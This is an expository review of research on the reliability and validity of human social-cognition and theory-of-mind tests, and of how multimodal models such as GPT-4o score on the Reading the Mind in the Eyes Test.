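The most widely studied test of social cognition is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or RMET. The test taker looks at 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes and picks one of four words for what the person is thinking or feeling. Guessing throughout would give an average score of 9. An earlier version had 25 photographs with two words each. According to *Test-retest reliability of the ‘Reading the Mind in the Eyes’ test* (Fernández-Abascal, Cabello and colleagues, 2013), that version didn't separate high scorers well enough, so its developers added photographs and doubled the number of words to choose from.

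TASIT, the test with acted video scenes, has three parts. *Reliability and Validity of a Short Version of the Norwegian Awareness of Social Inference Test* (Matre, Johansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that closely follows the Australian original. Part one has 28 clips, each of an actor showing one of six emotions or a neutral state. Part two has 15 conversations, and the test taker judges whether a speaker is sincere or sarcastic. Part three has 16 conversations with more context, in which somebody is lying or being sarcastic. After each conversation in parts two and three, the test taker answers four yes/no questions about what the characters believe, intend, feel and do. Guessing would therefore earn about 32 of the 64 points in part three.

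In the Hinting Task, the test taker explains what a character meant by a hint in each of ten exchanges. A correct explanation earns two points. After a wrong explanation, the examiner reads a second hint, and a correct answer then earns one point, so the maximum score is 20. The Faux Pas Test uses short stories. In some of them, a character says something awkward without realising it, and the test taker has to notice this and explain what went wrong. The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC) is a short film about friends spending an evening together. It stops repeatedly for questions about what the characters think, feel or intend.

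The correct answers on these tests are less certain than those on an arithmetic test. When Fernández-Abascal and colleagues gave a Spanish RMET to 358 psychology undergraduates, 39% chose the keyed word for photograph 19 and 36% chose the same alternative. They leave open whether the item is hard or ambiguous. In the Norwegian TASIT, only about half the participants, with or without a brain injury, recognised one actor's disgust. Of the 74 wrong answers to the clips of surprise, 60 were "happy". Errors this uniform are probably due more to the clips than to the people watching them. Matre and colleagues dropped all the surprise clips from their short version, as the developers of the Australian short version had done.

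### How stable the scores are

Tsui and colleagues pooled reliability data from 90 studies of 27 theory-of-mind tasks. The studies covered 15,599 people without a psychiatric diagnosis, 2,771 with schizophrenia and 690 with autism, all aged 16 or over. Only 26 of the studies tested people twice, typically about three weeks apart. The table gives their retest reliability, with the number of studies in brackets. In one of the tasks listed, the Social Attribution Task, people watch geometric shapes act out a short drama and answer multiple-choice questions about it. The cut-offs for satisfactory reliability are 0.70 for an ordinary correlation and 0.75 for an intraclass correlation (ICC).

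| Test | Nonclinical adults | People with schizophrenia | Autistic adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMET | correlation 0.71 (5), ICC 0.76 (7) | 0.73 (4) | no studies |
| TASIT, part three | 0.62 (3) | 0.62 (5) | no studies |
| Hinting Task | 0.53 (4) | 0.65 (5) | no studies |
| Faux Pas Test | no studies | 0.76 (1) | no studies |
| MASC | 0.89 (1) | no separate figure | 0.92 (1) |
| Social Attribution Task | 0.55 (1) | 0.64 (2) | no studies |

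The figures are ordinary correlations unless marked otherwise, but the review labels the MASC's figures both ways. Tsui and colleagues recommend the MASC and the Faux Pas Test for clinical and research use, but they acknowledge that there is little evidence. Each test's retest figure comes from a single study. The RMET's figures are lower but much better supported. For TASIT in nonclinical adults, the 95% confidence interval in the review's summary table runs from 0.08 to 0.88, so the estimate of 0.62 is very imprecise. None of the tests has enough studies showing that it reaches the 0.90 to 0.95 recommended in a standard textbook for decisions about individual patients.

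Fernández-Abascal and colleagues tested their students again after a year. The average barely moved, from 27.18 to 27.24 out of 36, and the ICC was 0.63. They concluded that the test is reliable and stable. But the changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of 3.12 points, so about one student in twenty rose or fell by more than six points. Because students' scores had a standard deviation of only about 3.6 points, a six-point drop would take an average student to roughly the bottom twentieth of the group. A single score therefore predicts rather little about where a person will stand a year later, even though the group average was stable.

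TASIT's low figures may have a simpler cause, because Tsui and colleagues suspect that its two forms aren't equivalent. The forms use different scenes, and researchers often give one at the first session and the other at the second. If the forms aren't equivalent, the figure of 0.62 partly reflects differences between the scenes, and so mixes retest reliability with parallel-forms reliability.

Matre and colleagues gave the Norwegian version twice, 16 weeks apart, to people with brain injuries. The total score had an ICC of 0.59 for the full test and 0.85 for the short version, which contains about half the videos. These ICCs are for the average of two sessions, which is more reliable than the single session a patient would normally have. The single-session equivalents are about 0.42 and 0.74. Oddly, the full test's total had a lower ICC than any of its parts, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.88,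 and the paper doesn't explain why. The short version's ICC may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose its items and checked its reliability on the same data.

### Why healthy adults can be harder to rank

Of the tests in the table, the Hinting Task shows the clearest gap between groups, with a retest correlation of 0.65 in people with schizophrenia and 0.53 in nonclinical adults. This gap could arise even if the amount of measurement error were the same in both groups, so it does not establish that the test measures nonclinical adults less precisely.

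A small difference in the spread of scores could account for the whole gap between the correlations, 0.65 for patients and 0.53 for healthy adults. If we treat the correlations as reliabilities, meaning the share of variance that comes from true scores, and set the error variance at 1 in both groups, the true variance is 1.87 for patients (1.87 / 2.87 = 0.65) and 1.12 for healthy adults (1.12 / 2.12 = 0.53). The total variances are then 2.87 and 2.12, so the healthy adults' standard deviation needs to be only about 14% smaller than the patients' to produce the gap.

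Healthy adults probably have a narrower spread of scores on this test because many of them get nearly everything right. Tsui and colleagues cite a study in which about a fifth of undergraduates scored at ceiling on the Hinting Task, and a review in which about half of the theory-of-mind tasks had a ceiling on at least one subscale in neurotypical people. Two people who both score 20 out of 20 may differ considerably in how quickly or subtly they read others, but their scores don't show this difference.

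When nearly everyone answers a test item correctly, the correlation between two sittings can be low even if most people get the same result both times. In the Spanish study, 96% of the students answered item 18 of the RMET, a single photograph, correctly the first time and 95% did so a year later. The outcome was the same both times for 330 of the 358 students, but about 328 would have matched even if the answers in the two years had been unrelated, because nearly everyone gets the item right. The correlation between the two years was 0.10, too small to be statistically significant.

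*Measuring mentalizing* (Klein, Springfield and colleagues, 2020) compared the Hinting Task's original scoring with stricter criteria in several hundred patients and controls. The stricter criteria lowered average scores and reduced ceiling effects, but they didn't improve retest reliability or internal consistency, which remained particularly weak in healthy controls. So ceiling effects can't fully explain the weak reliability. People may also remember the second hints from the first session, and some will remember more than others.

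Reliability estimates are not always lower in healthy adults. The RMET is about as repeatable in nonclinical adults as in people with schizophrenia, and for TASIT the two estimates are nearly identical. Of the tests Tsui and colleagues could compare statistically, only the Hinting Task differed significantly between the groups. However, they found that the RMET and TASIT had better internal consistency in nonclinical samples whose scores varied more, as the formula predicts.

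Many of these tests may be better at detecting an impairment than at measuring the ordinary range of ability. Matre and colleagues say that the Norwegian TASIT is deliberately easy for people without an impairment. That makes sense in a hospital, where the test is used to find patients who need help, but it makes the test much less useful for ranking competent people or detecting small differences between capable models.

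### The tests that SCOPE recommended

The largest attempt to choose among these instruments was the Social Cognition Psychometric Evaluation (SCOPE), which ran in the United States from 2012 to 2017. It aimed to find measures good enough for clinical trials in schizophrenia. *Study Protocol*, which describes a similar Japanese project, reports that SCOPE narrowed 108 candidate measures to six.

An expert panel agreed on four domains of social cognition: emotion processing, social perception, theory of mind, and attributional style (how a person habitually explains other people's behaviour). It then chose eight existing tasks. In the initial trial, described in *Results of the Initial Psychometric Study*, 179 outpatients with schizophrenia and 104 healthy people took all eight tasks twice, two to four weeks apart. *Social Cognition Psychometric Evaluation* (Pinkham, Harvey and Penn, 2017)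 reports the final trial, in which 218 patients and 154 healthy people took a mixture of old, modified and new tasks.

The researchers judged each task on six criteria:

- retest reliability
- usefulness for repeated testing, which depends mainly on the absence of floor and ceiling effects
- relation to how well patients function
- practicality and how pleasant people find the task
- difference in scores between patients and healthy people
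- internal consistency

They gave little weight to internal consistency, and they couldn't judge whether scores respond to treatment, because SCOPE didn't include a trial of one.

For schizophrenia, Pinkham and colleagues recommend the Hinting Task and two emotion recognition tests, one with photographs of faces and the other with short videos of an actor. They call for further study of the RMET and TASIT, which were somewhat weaker. The Social Attribution Task did worse, and they advise caution about using it in trials.

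SCOPE chose the Hinting Task even though its retest correlation in schizophrenia misses the cut-off in the table. SCOPE accepted correlations of 0.60 or higher, while Tsui and colleagues require 0.70. The lower threshold is defensible for a trial that compares group averages, because a larger sample can make up for noisy scores, but it is harder to defend for ranking individuals. SCOPE didn't include the MASC or the Faux Pas Test in either trial, so their absence from its list isn't evidence against them.

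In *Psychometric Evaluation of Social Cognitive Measures for Adults with Autism*, Morrison, Pinkham and colleagues (2019) extended the project to autism, comparing 103 autistic adults with 95 controls on 11 tasks. Eight tasks had adequate to strong psychometric properties. The two groups differed most on TASIT and the Hinting Task, and no task had a ceiling or floor effect in the autistic group. According to Tsui and colleagues' summary, SCOPE recommended the Hinting Task for schizophrenia and autism, and TASIT part three for autism only. It recommended no theory-of-mind task for the nonclinical population, which usually provides the human average in comparisons with AI.

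SCOPE also compared the scores with measures of patients' everyday functioning and social behaviour. Patients did exercises that tested whether they could manage everyday tasks, and took part in role-played conversations, which an expert rated for social competence. Someone who knew the patient well also rated their daily functioning. The photograph test of emotion recognition at first predicted these outcomes relatively poorly, so Pinkham and colleagues added response times and asked people how confident they were in each answer. In their earlier work, patients' awareness of their own ability had predicted outcomes better than their scores had. For the Hinting Task, Klein and colleagues found that stricter marking strengthened the relation between scores and outcomes in people with chronic schizophrenia, but did not improve reliability.

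In schizophrenia, a meta-analysis in the *European Psychiatric Association guidance* found small to medium associations between social cognition and how well patients function in daily life. Social cognition explained more of the differences in functioning than memory, attention and similar abilities did. But associations of this size leave most of the differences between patients unexplained, and they may not be the same in healthy adults.

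### Whether the tests measure one ability

Whether different tests measure the same thing is a separate problem from reliability, and psychologists had trouble with it long before the term "theory of mind" existed. Their early written tests of social intelligence overlapped heavily with verbal intelligence, and results tended to group by testing method. In one study that Weis and Süß review, Brown and Anthony (1990) collected academic test scores, along with peer ratings and self-ratings of social behaviour and personality. The data formed three factors, one for each of these types of measure.

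Later researchers measured each ability with several methods so that they could statistically separate the ability from the method. Wong and colleagues (1995) did this for academic intelligence, social perception and social behaviour. They filmed a first meeting between a man and a woman and had raters judge how effectively the participants behaved. Even after allowing for method, they found that social perception correlated more strongly with academic intelligence (0.67) than with behaviour in the meeting (0.54). In a second study, they separated social insight and social knowledge from academic intelligence, although both were still positively related to it.

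Weis and Süß thought that better material might help, and Weis later built a new test battery from recordings of real people. *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct* (Weis, 2008) describes how eight volunteers let the researchers record parts of their private and public lives. The test taker reads, hears or watches scenes from a volunteer's life, then rates what the volunteer felt and thought and how he or she related to the other people present. These ratings are scored against the volunteer's own answers, which avoids the difficulty with acted scenes, although volunteers may not always know or admit what they felt. Other tasks test memory for social details.

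Weis tested 126 students, then a more varied group of 182 adults. Social understanding was almost unrelated to academic reasoning, with correlations of 0.00 and 0.14, a separation that most earlier tests had failed to achieve. But social understanding and social memory correlated with each other at only 0.35 among the students and 0.20 among the adults, and the adult data gave no support for a general social intelligence behind them. Social memory correlated more strongly with ordinary memory, at 0.42 and 0.67. The battery also did not correlate as expected with an existing test of sensitivity to nonverbal cues. Separation from academic intelligence is therefore not enough to show that a test measures something social, because a test can also achieve it by measuring something that no other test picks up.

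Theory-of-mind tests also correlate weakly with one another. Warnell and Redcay (2019) gave varied sets of tasks to preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults, and found minimal correlations at every age. Tsui and colleagues cite a review that also found weak and inconsistent correlations, and they suspect a jingle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name.

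Poor reliability weakens correlations between tests, but only up to a point. If TASIT part three and the Hinting Task measured exactly the same ability in healthy adults, they should still correlate at about 0.57, the square root of the product of their reliabilities (0.62 and 0.53). With those reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.40 would imply a true correlation of about 0.70, which would suggest closely related abilities, while an observed correlation of 0.10 would imply only about 0.17. Measurement error can therefore explain why the tests agree imperfectly, but correlations near zero still wouldn't be evidence that they measure a single ability.

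Results from the SCOPE tasks look more coherent. Browne and colleagues (2016), in *Social cognition in schizophrenia*, found that a single factor fitted the scores of both patients and healthy controls at both sessions, and that this factor was associated with social functioning in both groups. This is some of the best evidence for a common ability. However, one factor can fit a set of tests even if each test is only loosely related to it. The factor may also include general abilities that help with any test, such as attention and verbal comprehension.

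In autistic adults, Morrison and colleagues found two factors instead, one for perceiving faces, movements and emotions and one for working out what people think and intend. Task scores were related to IQ but not redundant with it. If the structure differs between autism and schizophrenia, the same total score may not mean the same thing in both groups, which is again the problem of measurement invariance. The European guidance reviews the studies of this question, reports that they disagree, and recommends no factor model.

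Some of the confusion comes from how researchers use the tests. In their review, *Methodological issues in social cognition research in autism spectrum disorder and schizophrenia*, Konstantin, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2023) point out that researchers describe the same measure as assessing different domains in different studies. A paper on "emotion recognition" and another on "theory of mind" may therefore report scores from the same test.

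### What the RMET measures

The RMET is the best example, because psychologists have used it under both names. Quesque and Rossetti (2020) proposed two criteria for deciding whether a task tests theory of mind. The mentalizing criterion requires people to succeed by inferring a mental state rather than through a simpler process, such as a learned association. The nonmerging criterion requires them to keep the other person's mental state separate from their own. For example, somebody who knows that a surprise party is planned has to set that knowledge aside to predict what the guest of honour expects.

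Tsui and colleagues applied these criteria to the tasks in their review. The Hinting Task, TASIT part three, the Faux Pas Test and the MASC met both, while the RMET met neither. Someone taking the RMET can pick the right answer by having learned that narrowed eyes go with the word "suspicious", without considering what the person in the photograph suspects or knows. The RMET is one of the most repeatable tests in the review, but by these criteria it is also one of the weakest measures of theory of mind. The criteria are open to dispute, and Tsui and colleagues themselves call the separation of self and other ambiguous, since people can hardly understand others without drawing on their own experience.

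Oakley and colleagues (2016) tested whether the RMET measures theory of mind or emotion recognition. Many autistic people also have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, which can impair the recognition of emotion in faces. The researchers therefore compared autistic people with non-autistic people who had similar levels of alexithymia. The two groups did equally well on the RMET, but the autistic group did worse on the MASC. Alexithymia affected scores on the RMET but not on the MASC. These results suggest that the RMET measures emotion recognition, and that alexithymia caused the low scores of autistic people, which had long been a main argument for the RMET's validity as a test of theory of mind.

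Higgins and colleagues (2024) looked for six kinds of validity and reliability evidence in 1,461 studies that had used the RMET. They found that 63% of the studies reported none, and the evidence in the others often fell short of accepted standards. This doesn't prove that the scores are invalid, but it does mean that the test's popularity isn't evidence of its validity.

The RMET's defenders cite a good deal of evidence. Fernández-Abascal and colleagues, who include the test's main developer, Simon Baron-Cohen, cite studies in which people with schizophrenia, autism, eating disorders or social anxiety scored lower than typical people. Researchers have obtained useful results with translations into several languages. The items vary in difficulty, and the test's retest reliability is higher than that of most rival tests. Tsui and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an acceptable internal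 consistency of 0.73 across various populations, although their own estimate for nonclinical adults is 0.65.

This is decent evidence that the RMET measures something stable and relevant to social difficulties. It doesn't establish what that is, because a test of emotion recognition would produce most of the same results. The test probably deserves a narrower name. Recognising emotions from faces is part of social cognition, and a score can be informative about that ability without measuring theory of mind.

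Even under the narrower name, the test requires people to know words for mental states, most of them complex, as Fernández-Abascal and colleagues acknowledge. SCOPE's experts also worried that someone might recognise an expression but not know the word for it. Pinkham and colleagues therefore put definitions on the same screen as each photograph, to encourage people to make more use of the glossary that comes with the test. The definitions should help people with a limited vocabulary, but they must still match a face to a word, and that format may favour a language model for reasons unrelated to its ability to read faces.

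## Whether human test scores predict behaviour in real interaction

A high test score predicts good social behaviour only if people who read social scenes well also deal well with others. Psychologists have tested this assumption mostly in people with schizophrenia and, more recently, in autistic adults. The links they have found are generally weak, and their size depends a good deal on who judges the behaviour.

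### Five minutes with a stranger

The most direct check is to test people and then have them talk to somebody. Morrison, DeBrabander and colleagues (2020) did this with 67 autistic and 58 non-autistic men in *Social Cognition, Social Skill, and Social Motivation Minimally Predict Social Interaction Outcomes*. Each pair had two autistic men, two non-autistic men or one of each. The paper's counts of the pairs range from 55 to 70, although 125 people can form at most 62 pairs if each takes part once.

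The partners were strangers who sat facing each other for five minutes, with no instruction except to get to know each other. A camera recorded them while the experimenter stayed behind a partition. The researchers didn't tell participants their partner's diagnosis, though it came up in six conversations. Afterwards each man rated his partner on traits such as awkwardness, likeability and trustworthiness, and indicated whether he would like to spend time with him again. He also rated the quality of the conversation and how close he felt to his partner.

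Each participant took three tests of social cognition: matching photographs of faces, naming facial emotions, and part three of TASIT, which shows scenes of lying and sarcasm. A questionnaire measured his interest in having friends. Three trained raters, who didn't know the diagnoses, scored his social skill from the recording.

The autistic men had lower average scores on TASIT (52.1 against 56.0 out of 64), and their partners judged them less favourably. But within each group, men with higher scores hardly made better impressions than other men, which counts against the explanation that poor social cognition caused the poor impressions. The combined social cognition score had no significant overall effect on any of the ratings that a man gave or received, and neither did interest in friendship. The raters' score for social skill predicted only how awkward a man seemed to his partner. Morrison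 and colleagues suspect that the raters were also partly scoring awkwardness.

The paper gives no overall figure for variance explained, but squaring its correlations gives a rough estimate. The correlation between TASIT scores and the partner's rating of the conversation was almost exactly zero among autistic men and 0.14 among non-autistic men, or about 2% of the variance. The raters' skill score explained more for autistic men, at 7% of the variance in conversation quality and 11% in awkwardness. Only one of TASIT's 30 correlations with partners' ratings across the two groups was statistically significant. Autistic men with higher scores struck their partners as smarter (0.35).

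In the mixed pairs, non-autistic men with higher social cognition scores rated their conversations with autistic partners more highly, but those partners found high scorers more awkward than low scorers. Morrison and colleagues had not predicted this and advise caution until somebody replicates it. If the result is replicated, a high score can go with a better experience for one person and a worse one for the other.

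The study could easily have missed a modest relation between social cognition and conversation, so it doesn't show that social cognition is irrelevant. With about 60 people in each group, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from roughly −0.25 to 0.25, and the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect medium or large effects. Also, most participants were students, who probably vary less in social ability than the wider population.

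### Everyday functioning in schizophrenia

Research on schizophrenia has found larger correlations, in many more people. *The relationship between neurocognition and social cognition with functional outcomes in schizophrenia* (Fett, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2011) pooled 52 studies with 2,692 patients. The largest correlation, 0.48, was between theory of mind and community functioning, which includes work, independent living and relationships. Interviewers usually rated this outcome. The correlation came from only three studies, and its 95% interval ran from 0.32 to 0.61.

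That figure was probably too high. *Pathways to functional outcomes in schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Halverson, Orleans-Pobee and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis with 166 studies, some of them unpublished, and 12,868 people. The correlations were generally smaller, averaging 0.24 across all social cognition tests and outcomes. In the 32 studies that also measured memory, attention and similar abilities, social cognition explained 7.3% of the variance in functioning, including 4.8% that those other abilities did not explain.

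An average over all outcomes hides large differences between them. *Autistic Symptoms and Social Cognition Predict Real-World Outcomes in Patients With Schizophrenia* (Deste, Vita and colleagues, 2020) analysed data from 361 patients in the SCOPE project. A clinician, friend or relative rated each patient's relationships, daily activities and work skills. Ratings of relationships correlated at only 0.15 with TASIT and at about 0.10 with the RMET and the Hinting Task. The highest correlation with any of the social cognition tests was 0.22, for a test that uses short videos of an actor expressing emotions.

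Oddly, TASIT correlated more strongly with work skills (0.33) than with relationships. The RMET and the Hinting Task showed the same pattern, as did a general measure of memory and mental speed (0.34 for work and 0.19 for relationships), so the social tests may partly measure general ability. The patients' tendency to avoid other people correlated much more strongly with relationships (−0.41), possibly because people who avoid others have few chances to use their social skills.

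Self-reports are another common outcome measure, sometimes combined with other people's ratings. Lasagna, Kemp and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence accumulation during self-referential social processing captures social functioning and psychopathology dimensions*, asked 111 people aged 14 to 30 to judge whether photographed faces were looking at them. Sensitivity to gaze was strongly associated with RMET and TASIT scores, but only modestly with a measure of social functioning that combined self-reports with ratings by informants and interviewers.

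The table compares the main results.

| Source | Test | Outcome | Who judged it | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fett and colleagues | Theory of mind | Community functioning | Mostly interviewers | 0.48 | 23% |
| Halverson and colleagues | Theory of mind | Social skills | Mostly observers of role-play | 0.38 | 14% |
| Halverson and colleagues | All social cognition | All outcomes | Mixed | 0.24 | 6% |
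| Deste and colleagues | TASIT | Relationships | Informants | 0.15 | 2% |
| Morrison and colleagues | TASIT, non-autistic men | Conversation quality | Partners | 0.14 | 2% |
| Morrison and colleagues | TASIT, autistic men | Conversation quality | Partners | 0.00 | 0% |

Differences between the participants could explain some of the gap between the schizophrenia results and the conversation study. TASIT scores had a standard deviation of 7.5 points among Deste and colleagues' patients but only 4.0 among the non-autistic men in the conversation study, and a wider spread usually produces higher correlations. That can't be the whole explanation, because TASIT's correlation with the patients' relationships was only 0.15. A true correlation between 0.10 and 0.20 would fit both that result and the conversation study, so the two bodies of research conflict less than they seem to.

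Both meta-analyses used correlations between tests and outcomes measured at about the same time. These correlations can't show that good social cognition leads to a better social life, since people with more company also get more practice. Studies that follow people over time are better evidence of predictive validity, but their results are mixed. The *European Psychiatric Association guidance* describes a study of people at high risk of psychosis in which difficulty recognising anger was associated with poorer functioning a year later. *Cognition and social functioning in first episode psychosis*, a review of longitudinal studies, found that social cognition predicted later social functioning in some studies but had little or no relation to it in quite a few others.

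### Role-play and coded conversation

Role-play tests fall between a quiz and daily life. In the test Deste and colleagues used, the patient acts out meeting a new neighbour and then tries to persuade a landlord to fix a leak. An expert who doesn't know the diagnosis rates the recording for qualities such as fluency, clarity and social appropriateness, and for negotiation and persistence in the landlord scene.

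Unlike a quiz, role-play requires people to produce their own replies while somebody waits. Role-play scores correlated at 0.29 with informants' ratings of relationships, more strongly than any of the social cognition tests did, but the scores and ratings shared only about 8% of their variance.

One reason is that role-play measures what people can do, while daily life also depends on what they choose to do and on their circumstances. Fett and colleagues point out that money and social support affect a patient's relationships and work but have little influence on a role-play. A patient might negotiate skilfully with a landlord in a role-play but never phone their actual landlord. Researchers have also disagreed about whether role-play is a test or an outcome. Halverson and colleagues dropped a study that the earlier meta-analysis had included, because its conversation role-play was now classed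 as an outcome instead of a test.

Observers can also code ordinary conversation, as they did in the five-minute study. They practised together until they agreed on a fifth of the videos, then scored each behaviour on a nine-point scale. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.57 for repetitive talk to 0.95 for asking questions, with 0.73 for overall skill. Coders can score questions reliably because they can count them, but the count doesn't distinguish friendly curiosity from interrogation. Judging whether a question was tactful would come closer to measuring social competence, but coders would probably agree less often.

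Coders also need a standard of good behaviour, and people's standards differ. The manual in this study was based on non-autistic norms, so a man could lose points for unusual eye contact even if his partner didn't mind it.

Researchers also have less control over a coded conversation than over a role-play. In a role-play, every participant deals with the same neighbour and the same leak. In free conversation, a participant whose partner is talkative and asks good questions has a much easier five minutes than one whose partner gives one-word answers.

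### Watching and taking part

Schilbach, Timmermans and colleagues (2013) argue in *Toward a second-person neuroscience* that social cognition is fundamentally different when people interact with others than when they only observe them. If they are right, quizzes have a deeper problem than a lack of realism. Explaining a filmed quarrel and handling a real one would draw on partly different abilities, so someone could be good at explaining quarrels and bad at handling them.

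*On the relationship of online and offline social cognition* gives reasons why interacting with someone may differ from watching them. People in a conversation respond emotionally to each other, and these responses help them understand the other person. They can also test their guesses, for example by asking a friend whether she is upset, and so get information that someone watching a film can't. Understanding may even consist partly of the exchange itself, in which each person's reaction prompts the next.

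Some evidence supports the distinction. *Neural similarity between mentalizing and live social interaction* summarises brain-imaging studies in which engaging with a live partner activated a wider network than earlier studies had found with non-interactive tasks. *Toward an integrative account of social cognition* points out that even young children who fail tests based on stories about mistaken beliefs usually understand what the experimenter wants from them, so they can cooperate with another person before they can pass a test about other people's minds.

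The best argument for controlled tasks is that they can separate causes that are mixed together in live settings. A man who makes a good impression in five minutes may have read his partner's face well, or he may have told a good joke or happened to share a hobby. With a filmed scene, researchers can change only the speaker's expression and see whether viewers' answers change. The wider brain activity seen during interaction is also hard to interpret, since it could reflect greater interest or effort. *An Active-Inference Approach to Second-Person Neuroscience* accepts that interaction is different but acknowledges that the meaning of this activity remains unclear.

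Some experiments keep a live element while changing only one thing at a time. Cañigueral, Krishnan-Barman and Hamilton (2022), in *Social signalling as a framework for second-person neuroscience*, recommend varying whether a person is being watched. If someone smiles more when she believes her partner can see her, and nothing else has changed, the extra smiling is probably a signal to the partner. An experiment like this can identify what a behaviour is for, but it doesn't measure how well someone manages a whole conversation.

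The weak correlations in the five-minute study are expected if Schilbach and colleagues are right, but they don't strongly support their argument, because unreliable tests and ratings from a single partner would also produce weak correlations.

### Separating the person from the pair

A rating from one partner is a poor measure of a person's social competence because it also depends on the partner. Some people enjoy almost every conversation, and some pairs get on unusually well. In a round-robin design, every member of a group talks to every other member and both rate the conversation. Researchers can then divide each rating into parts:

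$$\text{rating} = \text{group average} + \text{actor effect} + \text{partner effect} + \text{relationship effect}$$

The actor effect is the rater's tendency to give high or low ratings to everyone. The partner effect is the rated person's tendency to receive high or low ratings from everyone. The relationship effect is what remains, and is specific to one person's view of another.

In this invented example, four people rate their conversations from 1 to 9.

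| Rater | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6.33 |
| Ben | 5 | – | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Chloe | 2 | 5 | – | 5 | 4.00 |
| Dev | 4 | 5 | 6 | – | 5.00 |
| Average received | 3.67 | 6.00 | 5.33 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Ana receives the lowest ratings, but her average of 3.67 is slightly unfair to her. She is the most generous rater in the group, and she is the only person who can't receive a rating from Ana. The formula for the partner effect corrects for this:

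$$\text{partner effect} = \frac{(n-1)^2 R + (n-1) G - n(n-1) M}{n(n-2)}$$

n is the number of people, R is the average rating a person receives, G is the average rating that person gives, and M is the group average. Ana's partner effect is (33 + 19 − 60) / 8, or −1. Swapping R and G gives her actor effect, which is +1. Ben has a partner effect of +1 and an actor effect of 0.

Ana's rating of Ben is 8. The group average is 5, Ana's generosity adds 1 and Ben's general appeal adds another, which makes 7. The remaining point is the relationship effect. Ben's rating of Ana also has a relationship effect of +1, so the two get on better than their usual ratings suggest. Ben would have looked like exceptionally good company if he had met only Ana, but average if he had met only Chloe or Dev.

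If each pair has only one conversation, the relationship effect also includes the influence of chance events, such as a headache or an unlucky choice of topic. Separating the relationship effect from chance would require the same pairs to talk more than once.

In the five-minute study, each man's ratings came from a single partner, so the researchers couldn't separate these effects. The "actor effects" they report are instead the influence of a man's own test score on the ratings he gives, and the "partner effects" are the influence of his partner's test score on those ratings.

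A study that pairs each person with only one partner can miss a moderately strong relation between test scores and behaviour. If we assume that partner effects, meaning how people generally respond to somebody, account for 20% of the variance in ratings, then a single rating measures them with a reliability of only 0.20. If TASIT has a reliability of 0.62 and a true correlation of 0.50 with the partner effect, the expected observed correlation is 0.50 × √(0.62 × 0.20), or about 0.18. Averaging the ratings of ten partners would raise their reliability to 0.71 and the expected correlation to 0.33. The same problem arises when people rate their conversations with AI models, although researchers can easily pair one model with hundreds of people.

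## Results when multimodal models take human social tests

Models can take most of the tests described so far almost exactly as people do. They get a photograph, a film or a short story, then a question and a list of possible answers. Many models have scored above the human average, some by a wide margin.

Nearly all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current models. Even research published in 2026 often tests GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The experiments are still worth studying because the same objections would apply to higher scores on these tests.

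### Upright and inverted eyes

Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, gave the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (RMET) to 51 people and to GPT-4o. Each person saw some photographs upright and others upside down. GPT-4o took the whole test 25 times with upright photographs and 25 times with inverted ones, and no information carried over between runs.

People find faces harder to read upside down, even though inverting a photograph leaves its light and dark patches unchanged. Psychologists have used this effect for decades to study how people process faces. In this experiment, inversion lowered people's accuracy by about 15% and roughly halved their odds of a correct answer. GPT-4o did better than people on the upright photographs but worse on the inverted ones. Inversion lowered its accuracy by more than 50% and cut its odds of a correct answer to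 about a twelfth of their upright level.

The second experiment used a newer test, which Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues introduced in *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)* (2024). The test has 37 colour photographs of people from several ethnic groups. The experiment had 400 human participants, and GPT-4o did 200 runs in each orientation. GPT-4o again scored higher than people on upright faces and lower on inverted ones. On the inverted faces, people scored above the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o scored below it. The 2026 journal version by Strachan and colleagues reports the same reversal.

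GPT-4o's score on the inverted eyes was below the 25% expected from random guessing. It may have detected something in the photographs and misread it, or it may have ignored them and chosen the same word from each set of four every time. In the second case, its score would depend on how many of those words happened to be correct. With 37 photographs, that score would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so anything from roughly 11% to 39% would be unsurprising. Doing 200 runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run repeats the same 37 choices.

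The drop may also be due mostly to trouble with rotated images rather than with faces. OpenAI warns that its models have this trouble, and some newer models still struggle with orientation. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, asked four commercial chat models which way the letter E was pointing on an eye chart. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%. A model that can't tell which way an E is pointing would probably have trouble with upside-down eyes, however well it understood people. One remedy is to test the component skills separately, as *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does for theory of mind, mental rotation and visual perspective-taking in 24 models.

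GPT-4o matched upright photographs of eyes to words for mental states better than the average person. This doesn't show that it had theory of mind, since the RMET is a doubtful measure of theory of mind even in people.

### What wrong answers reveal

An accuracy score counts all mistakes equally. Suppose two people each score 80%, but one makes careless slips that differ every time, while the other always mistakes a threatening expression for a scared one. Only the second person has a specific misunderstanding, which will recur whenever somebody looks threatening.

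Strachan and colleagues therefore looked at which wrong words people and GPT-4o chose on the newer test. For each mental state, they ranked the three wrong options from most to least popular and averaged the results. They then fitted a curve:

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{-\lambda x}}{e^{-\lambda} + e^{-2\lambda} + e^{-3\lambda}}$$

P(x) is the share of errors that go to the xth most popular wrong option, where x is 1, 2 or 3. The index λ measures how concentrated the errors are. If λ is 0, each wrong option gets a third of the errors. If λ is 1, the shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If λ is 2, the most popular wrong option gets 87%. GPT-4o's errors were far more concentrated than people's in both orientations.

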